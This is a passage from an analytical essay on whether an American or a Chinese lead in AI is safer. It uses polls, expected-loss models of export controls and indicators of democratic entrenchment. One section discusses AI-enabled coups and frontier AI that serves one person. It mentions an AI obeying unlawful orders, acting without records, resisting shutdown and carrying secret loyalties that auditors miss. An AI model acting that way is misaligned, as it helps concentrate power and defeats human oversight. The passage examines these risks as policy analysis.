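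If weakness explains China's restraint, China should become more aggressive as it grows stronger. It has done so in the South China Sea, where it has built military bases on artificial islands since 2013 and its coast guard now confronts Philippine boats much more often. But China has mostly used its new strength to press old claims close to home, and it has not fought another major war in more than four decades of rapid growth. That is some evidence for Panickssery's view, though China was getting rich from trade and had good reasons to avoid war whatever its leaders wanted.

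Even if he is right, the two other fears remain. A China that never invaded anyone could still pressure companies, pursue exiles and help friendly dictators stay in power. People who worry about AI making the CCP permanent are mostly worried about the 1.4 billion people it already governs.

### Does democratic decline change behaviour abroad?

Carothers asks how the decline of American democracy affects American power, and he finds damage of four kinds:

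- Attractiveness: other democracies have less reason to follow the United States, and Trump's support for autocratic leaders makes the world less democratic.
- Reliability: the two parties are now so far apart that foreign policy lurches whenever power changes hands.
- Effectiveness: the administration has cut the National Security Council's staff by about 80%, left more than 100 ambassadorships empty and closed USAID, the foreign aid agency, without consulting Congress.
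- Focus: the president's family has property and cryptocurrency deals in Gulf countries, which gives those governments a way to win favours. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

Swings in American foreign policy could make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Barack Obama signed a nuclear deal with Iran, Trump abandoned it, Joe Biden tried to revive it, and Trump then went to war with Iran before returning to negotiations. Chinese leaders considering limits on their own AI would have to wonder whether the next American president would honor the agreement. These swings began before Trump's second term, and Carothers expects them to outlast him because their causes go deeper than one administration.

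Carothers's paper is about lost power rather than worse behaviour, and a weaker United States might do less harm. But several of the changes he describes would make harmful decisions more likely. Officials who fear punishment are less willing to warn the president that a war will go badly, and a Congress that the president ignores can't point out what he has missed.

The Iraq War is a good reason not to overstate how much democratic decline endangers foreigners. Congress debated and authorised the war, the courts and the press were free, and the invasion still went ahead on false claims about Iraqi weapons. Most of the 64 covert operations O'Rourke studied also came long before the present decline. Healthy American institutions have often failed to protect foreigners, so there is less protection to lose as those institutions weaken. Carothers's evidence is stronger for the claim that decline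 makes American conduct more erratic than for the claim that it makes it more aggressive. The effects of decline are also hard to separate from Trump's own preferences, since a president with the same views and a stronger Congress might have imposed many of the same tariffs.

AI could make losing allies matter less to the United States. At present, an American president who treats allies badly suffers for it, because the country needs their bases, their trade and, to concentrate computing power, their chipmaking machines. A president with a large enough lead in AI might need allies much less.

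### Which country do people elsewhere trust?

Between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S*, report the results, which include these medians:

| What people said | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have a favourable opinion of the country | 20 | 36% | 46% |
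| They have confidence in its president "to do the right thing regarding world affairs" | 20 | 21% | 31% |
| Its government respects its own people's personal freedoms | 36 | 39% | 26% |
| It interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount | 17 middle-income | 75% | 45% |
| It is a somewhat or very reliable partner | 17 middle-income | 49% | 69% |
| It takes account of the interests of countries like theirs | 17 middle-income | 42% | 57% |

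People in these countries still tend to think the United States is freer at home, but more of them like China, and in the middle-income countries more also consider it reliable. They evidently judge a foreign power by more than its domestic freedom.

This change is recent. In 2023, the median favourable rating in the same 20 countries was 58% for the United States and 32% for China. The American rating has since fallen by 22 points and the Chinese rating has risen by 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability* describes the shift as more an American decline than a Chinese surge, which fits these figures. Much of the shift could disappear under a different president.

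Location also affects which country people prefer. Canadians and Mexicans, whose countries have recently been targets of American tariffs, now prefer China. People in Japan, South Korea, India and the Philippines, which have reasons to fear Chinese power, prefer the United States. But location doesn't explain everything, since Indonesians and Malaysians strongly prefer China even though both countries have disputes with it at sea.

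Polls about AI give mixed results, partly because they ask different questions:

- Regulation, 2025: Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the United States, whether they trusted each power to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.
- Regulation, 2026: The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports medians from seven middle-income countries of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The full survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, but Pew put this question to only some of them.
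- AI models, 2026: the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whose models they trusted. Apart from models from their own country, people trusted Japanese ones most and American ones almost as much, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

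The two Pew results for trust in China, 27% and 43%, cover different countries, so they don't show that trust jumped. The seven countries in the 2026 result include Pakistan, Bangladesh and Malaysia, where China is popular for other reasons. CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from Chinese state television, reports the result for 12 countries and regions and presents it as a Chinese victory. The Public First poll suggests that many people who admire Chinese AI would still rather use an American model.

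None of these polls asked who should have a decisive lead, and many people might answer "neither". *Poll shows rising trust in global institutions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that a Rockefeller Foundation survey of 34 countries in July and August 2026 found less comfort with American leadership and more trust in global institutions. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in the same week that trust in China's leadership was falling too.

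### Why past conduct is weak evidence about a decisive lead

China's restraint would be strong evidence of peaceful aims only if an ambitious China would have behaved differently. If a peaceful China had a 90% chance of avoiding distant wars, and an ambitious China too weak to win them had an 80% chance, then someone who began with even odds between the two should put the chance of a peaceful China at only 53%. The United States has fought more distant wars partly because it had the means, and nobody knows how many China would have fought with the same navy and bases.

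Neither country has ever had a decisive strategic advantage. The United States came closest between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to force Soviet troops out of eastern Europe, which is mildly encouraging. But it had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response.

Better evidence may come from places where each government had almost complete power over people who had not chosen it. This comparison favours the United States by a wide margin. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, helped both become democracies and gave back self-government within a few years. The CCP promised autonomy to Tibet in 1951 and to Hong Kong in 1984, and broke both promises. In Xinjiang it detained Uyghurs on a huge scale.

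Even so, the American cases are old, and the best of them may be unusual. The United States also governed the Philippines for almost half a century, after a war in which at least 200,000 civilians died, mostly from hunger and disease. Washington acted in its own interest when it treated Germany and Japan well, because it wanted their help against the Soviet Union. A country with a decisive lead in AI would have no such rival, so it would not need other countries' help.

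## At what point the case for American concentration would fail

Someone can think an American lead in AI would be better for the world than a Chinese one and still oppose export controls that widen America's lead, because the controls may change how the American government behaves as well as which country leads. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how far apart these two judgements can be.

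### When China would become the better leader

Let *p* be the chance that an American lead ends in entrenchment, and let *q* be the same chance for a Chinese lead. A free outcome, in which people can still remove their rulers, is worth 1. An entrenched American regime is worth *a* and an entrenched Chinese regime is worth *b*, both less than 1. On average, an American lead then loses *p*(1 − *a*) and a Chinese lead loses *q*(1 − *b*), so America is preferable when

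*p*(1 − *a*) < *q*(1 − *b*).

Suppose *q* is 0.9, because China is already a one-party state that AI could make permanent. Suppose also that *b* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2. *a* is lower because the rest of the world would find it harder to escape an American dictatorship with most of the world's compute. The right side is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and America is preferable as long as *p* is below 0.63 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.79.

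On these numbers, an American lead could be more likely than not to end in permanent rule and still be the better option. But the limit on that probability depends heavily on how bad each regime would be. If an entrenched American regime were worth 0 and a Chinese one were worth 0.5, the limit would fall to 0.45.

### Why concentration can fail much sooner

Export controls change the odds of a Chinese or American lead without making either certain, and they may also change *p*. Suppose that *q* is still 0.9 and that either kind of entrenchment causes a loss of 0.8. Suppose also that tighter controls cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 10% but raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.3.

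| | Without tighter controls | With tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from American entrenchment | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 |
| Loss from Chinese entrenchment | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.144 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072 |
| Total expected loss | 0.272 | 0.288 |

The controls halve the danger from China but still make the world worse off. Their benefits and harms are equal when *p* is about 0.28. Even with the controls, China in this example is three times as likely as the United States to end in entrenchment, so a person who opposed the controls would have no reason to prefer China.

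Above 0.28, the controls fail because they themselves have raised *p* by more than about 8 percentage points. If something else raised *p* to 0.28 whether or not the controls were in place, they would still help, so 0.28 is not a danger level for American democracy.

Democratic decline matters because it shrinks the increase that controls can cause before they do more harm than good. Their benefit comes from replacing some Chinese leads with American ones, and each replacement is worth less as *p* gets closer to *q*:

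| *p* without tighter controls | Largest rise in *p* if controls cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 10% | Largest rise if they cut it from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.8 points | 31 points |
| 0.4 | 5.6 points | 22 points |
| 0.6 | 3.3 points | 13 points |
| 0.8 | 1.1 points | 4.4 points |

The last column shows how much depends on what export controls achieve. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an American compute advantage of about 10 to 1. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the same essay claims that export controls could determine whether the advantage is 30 to 1 or 1.7 to 1. If that is right, and if compute decides who leads, controls could cut the chance of a Chinese lead by much more than 10 percentage points.

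### Do controls raise the risk at home?

Nobody has measured whether export controls make American entrenchment more likely, but there are reasons to think some of them could.

Export-control law gives the executive branch power over American companies as well as foreign buyers. In June 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the Commerce Department told a leading American AI company that it needed licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government cited cyber security, a serious concern, but a president who wanted to punish an AI company could use the same power without a vote in Congress.

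Concentration could also go well beyond keeping chips from China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a US-led project, run jointly by allied governments and companies, that might get the most advanced chips first or even be the only buyer. The paper acknowledges that this "would be a concentration of power", because it would reduce the number of projects at the frontier from perhaps four to perhaps one. If the managers of a single project refused an unlawful order, the president would have no other supplier. But the president could replace them more easily than the managers of four companies, especially if the government helped to run the project.

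Ordinary chip controls do much less. They stop Nvidia from selling to Chinese buyers, but they don't determine which Americans get the chips. They might even lower *p*. Anthropic expects a longer lead to give democracies more time to set rules, and governments often claim new powers when they feel threatened. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld the order that had removed them from their homes. A president who feared that China was about to pull ahead in AI might find it easier to justify emergency measures than one with a comfortable lead.

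Chip controls alone therefore probably raise *p* by less than 8 points, if they raise it at all. Licensing powers over American models are more worrying, particularly if courts can't quickly review how the president uses them. A single national project could plausibly raise *p* by more than 8 points on its own. The case for "concentration" depends on which of these policies people mean by the term.

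### Adding the risk of war

The model so far leaves out the possibility that China would resist. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would destroy the rival's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would preserve that ability even against a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might strike early in a crisis.

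*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that China might try a smaller attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on American AI facilities. Beijing might hope that the United States would not start a nuclear war over it. The paper also argues that a decisive American lead won't last if China can steal the research, but that China has more reason to attack if it can't.

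A small increase in the chance of war would change the result. If controls left *p* at 0.2 in the earlier example, they would cut the expected loss from 0.272 to 0.216. That benefit would disappear if controls also made a war that destroyed everything of value about 7 percentage points more likely. If controls raised *p* to 0.25 as well, an increase in war risk of less than 3 points would be enough.

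A clear American lead could also reduce the risk of war if Chinese leaders decided they could not win. It would do so more reliably if they believed the United States would not use its lead to overthrow them.

### What other models found

In 2024 the blogger niplav built a more detailed model of whether the United States should race China to transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain number many times from a range of plausible values and averages the results. Human extinction scores 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds the technology first, without time pressure, scores about 1.

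| Who builds it first | Average chance of existential catastrophe | Average value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, if the United States doesn't race | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing scored 0.754 on average and not racing scored 0.722, the opposite of what niplav had expected. But trying to set up the consortium instead of racing scored 0.774 if the attempt had a 20% chance of success, and 0.748, slightly below racing, if it had a 10% chance. These averages put the break-even chance at about 13%.

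The advantage of racing is small enough for democratic decline to erase it. The averages imply that the United States wins only about 53% of the simulated races. If the value of an American-led future fell from 0.95 to about 0.88, racing would be no better than holding back. Someone who became more pessimistic about American institutions could easily lower their estimate that much. niplav already put a 35% chance on the people in charge of American AI ignoring the public and taking all power for themselves, and gave this as one reason for scoring a Chinese-led future so close to an American one.

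Critics found problems with the model's structure too. It assumes that China is certain to build transformative AI first if the United States doesn't race and the consortium fails. It also leaves out how each country would respond to the other's choices, as niplav conceded. niplav personally puts the chance of catastrophe at about 55%, far above the 10% in the model.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. If the reward for being first is larger than the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate, even when both would be better off if neither did. The two countries are identical, so the model gives no basis for choosing which should lead. It does suggest that a policy that makes coming first more valuable will make cooperation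 harder.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think the dangers of a race are so great that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. LawAI, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a footrace in which the winner gets a prize and the loser a punishment. A runner with a long head start should keep going, but two level runners would do better to call it off. By this reasoning, a large American lead makes an agreement less attractive to Washington, although it may make one more attractive to Beijing.

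None of these models can support a precise answer. Strange Loop Canon, writing about safety rules, listed five uncertainties, including how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to align. If each has four possible settings, there are 1,024 combinations, and a rule that has little downside in some of them could mean losing the race in others. The same is true of export controls.

### From probabilities to events

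Nobody can observe *p*, but some events should change people's estimates of it. If an event is five times as likely in a country heading for entrenchment as in one that isn't, somebody who began with *p* at 0.2 should raise it to about 0.56 after the event occurs. That is below the limit of 0.79, so they should still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But in the example where controls cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 10%, the largest rise in *p* they should accept would fall from about 8 points to 4.

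A second, independent event of the same strength would raise *p* to 0.86, and China would then be the less dangerous leader. Four possible events might be that strong.

### Open defiance of the Supreme Court

The government could usually appeal the lower-court orders that judges found it had violated, but it can't appeal a final order of the Supreme Court. A president who openly refused to obey one would be claiming that no court could bind him, and every soldier and official would have to decide whether to obey the president or the Court.

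The dispute over Kilmar Abrego Garcia shows how hard it can be to tell whether a government is defying the courts. In 2019 an immigration judge barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador, where he was likely to face persecution. *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026), a commentary from the progressive legal site Balls & Strikes, says the administration sent him there anyway in March 2025. In April the Supreme Court said the government had to "facilitate" his release. Officials argued that this required little of them, and he did not return until June, when they brought him back to face criminal charges. Critics called this defiance, but the administration said it had complied.

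Ordinary legal manoeuvres can look like defiance. After the Supreme Court struck down his tariffs, for example, Trump replaced them using a different law, as presidents often do when they lose a case. Even real defiance doesn't always lead to dictatorship. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney's ruling against the military detention of a suspected Confederate supporter, but he still held the 1864 election, which he expected to lose.

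So far the administration has argued about what the Supreme Court's orders mean instead of announcing that it won't obey them. In *Constitutional Collision Course*, Perryman and Gilbert (2026) want Congress to do more to support federal judges when officials don't comply. If Congress did, open defiance would have political consequences before it reached the Supreme Court.

### A cancelled or overridden election

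Elections are the only check that can remove a president's whole administration at once. The United States held them during the Civil War and both world wars. Congress sets the date by law, so a president who cancelled a federal election would be claiming a power no president has had.

Overriding an election result is a more realistic danger and easier to misread. The warning sign would be officials replacing or ignoring a result after the lawful process had confirmed it. Recounts and lawsuits are normal, and throwing out a result can be legitimate. In 2019 North Carolina's election board protected a U.S. House election by throwing out the result and ordering a new vote, because an operative working for the Republican candidate had run an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots.

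Trump accepted the Democratic victory in the midterms, but Grossman (2026), in *Massive Midterm Rebuke, Still More Democratic Backsliding*, gives two reasons not to be too reassured. Grossman thinks Trump had spent months preparing to contest a narrow loss and gave up because the loss was so large. Trump also was not on the ballot, so he was not personally at risk. Both are judgements about his motives, but they are further reasons to treat 2028 as the harder test.

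### A president who stays too long

The Constitution automatically ends a president's term at noon on January 20, and the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. A president who stayed past that date would have overridden both limits, and other governments would have to decide whether to deal with that president or the lawful successor.

Trump has made conflicting statements about seeking a third term. Soon after returning to office, he told NBC News that there were "methods" for doing so. One was to run as JD Vance's vice president in 2028 and have Vance step aside. In August 2026 he called the law against a third term "very strong" (Roll Call, *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked*, 2026) and talked about sitting at home while his successor took credit for his work (ABC News, *Trump still teases a third presidential run*, 2026). But in October he said he believed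 he had the right to run again (von Lehe, *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*, 2026).

Brian Kalt, a constitutional law professor, told the Associated Press that Trump could later point to these remarks as proof either that he had always planned to leave or that he had never ruled out staying. A president also has an ordinary political reason to hint at running again. A professor interviewed by Roll Call noted that Franklin Roosevelt's hedging before the 1940 election kept other Democrats from starting campaigns.

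Bettors took the hints less seriously over time. The betting odds of Trump becoming the 2028 Republican nominee fell from over 6% in 2025 to about 2% in August 2026, according to *Trump's Third Term* (Mehlhorn, 2026). Mehlhorn thinks confidence that Trump will leave is itself a danger, because Republicans who expect him to go soon see less need to stand up to him.

The route through Vance would make this sign hard to judge. Most scholars think the 12th Amendment blocks this route, since it bars anyone constitutionally ineligible to be president from becoming vice president. Supporters could reply that the 22nd Amendment limits only how often someone can be *elected* president. If the Supreme Court agreed, Trump could stay in power longer without breaking the law as the Court understood it, and a strict test of staying "past the legal term" would not detect this.

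### Frontier AI that answers to one person

This is the most important of the four signs, because it could make the other three possible. In the kind of takeover that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes, a president could ignore a court or an election with the help of very few people.

It would be alarming if the president's AI obeyed unlawful orders, if he could use it without leaving records that inspectors or Congress could read, or if nobody else had the authority to switch it off. Military AI that follows the president's lawful orders is not a warning sign, because he already commands the armed forces. Nor is a company's AI model that follows the company's instructions.

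No public evidence shows that the US government has such a system. This is less reassuring than the absence of the other three signs, because even auditors can miss a system's secret loyalty, while everybody would notice a cancelled election. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides partial evidence, since the department accepted the law as a limit on its use of Claude but acted against a supplier that insisted on further limits.

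### What these signs would miss

American democracy could decline a long way without setting off any of the four alarms. *'A huge grab of power'* (Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the administration largely refused to follow many of Congress's instructions on foreign aid, probably illegally. It did so without defying the Supreme Court, interfering with an election or extending anyone's term. But if presidents can ignore Congress's spending decisions, Congress can't stop an AI programme by writing limits into a budget.

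The political scientists Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Daniel Ziblatt have proposed a threshold that would catch more of this. In an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they suggest asking what people risk by opposing the government. In a democracy, people can publish criticism, support opposition candidates or protest peacefully without fear of retribution. If they first have to consider the risk of tax audits, investigations or lawsuits, the country has crossed the threshold.

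Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt later judged that the United States had met their own test, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that in Trump's second term it "has descended into competitive authoritarianism". In such a system, parties still compete in real elections, but the government abuses its power to punish critics and weaken its opponents. Trump's supporters reject this description, and many say that prosecutors treated Trump unfairly under President Biden.

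Even if the three are right, they have identified the point at which full democracy ended, not the point at which China would become the safer leader. Oppositions can win under competitive authoritarianism, as Hungary's did in April 2026 and America's did in November, so *p* could still be far below 0.79. But their verdict is a problem for people who justify an American lead by saying that democracies should be in charge. Katzke and Futerman, for example, agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, but only "assuming the US maintains this character", meaning its liberal, democratic and republican character. They don't say how to tell whether it has.

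### If China improved

The gap between the two countries could also narrow because of changes in China. If *q* fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the limit on *p* in the first example would drop from 0.79 to 0.44. In the second example, controls would do more harm than good if they raised *p* by more than about 3 points, compared with 8 before.

The best evidence of a lower *q* would be that somebody in China could stop the party's leader. For example, a court might overrule the central leadership, or the party might restore term limits and follow them even when the leader wanted to stay. A successor with his own supporters would be weaker evidence, because that would not show that Chinese citizens had gained any power.

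People could easily mistake economic reform in China for political reform, but Deng's reforms left the party's power to choose the country's rulers intact. They could also read too much into safer Chinese AI. Better testing would make a Chinese lab less likely to lose control of its AI, which is a good reason to worry less about a Chinese lead, but the party could use well-controlled AI to stay in power more effectively.

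China could also become less frightening if an entrenched CCP governed more gently, which would raise *b* without changing *q*. With *b* at 0.5 and *q* still at 0.9, the limit on *p* would be 0.56. There is currently little evidence that *q* is falling or *b* is rising, since Xi has concentrated power and keeps purging possible rivals.

### A threshold that people notice too late

The main objection to any threshold is that people may not recognise that it has been crossed until it is too late to act on it. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt point out that more than a decade after Hugo Chávez came to power, most Venezuelans still believed they lived in a democracy. Governments like his attack their rivals with lawsuits and tax audits, which look normal one at a time. According to Lawfare's discussion of Levitsky and Ziblatt's book *How Democracies Die*, Vladimir Putin, Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan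 and Peru's Alberto Fujimori each did only limited damage to democracy in his first year.

AI makes the problem worse because a president can't stay past the legal term before January 2029, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. By the time a president overstayed, AI might already have given them the means to ignore anyone who noticed.

Reacting late to the decline of American democracy would also achieve little. Washington can lift a ban on chip sales in a day, but another country needs years to build data centres and find the electricity to run them. An entrenched American government would have no reason to lift the ban anyway. If Japan, South Korea or European countries are to have enough compute to resist pressure from Washington, they have to build it while American democracy still works.

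Acting on earlier signs solves part of this problem but causes more false alarms. An event that is twice as likely in a country heading for entrenchment as in one that is not should raise *p* from 0.2 to about 0.33. That increase is serious, but it doesn't justify letting China lead. People also misjudge the danger in both directions. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Levitsky thinks many Americans believe that their Constitution or culture makes authoritarianism impossible, while others have decided that "the game is up". Before November 2026, some in the second group doubted that there would be fair midterms. Anyone who had abandoned the case for American leadership for that reason would have done so just before voters gave the president's opponents control of Congress.
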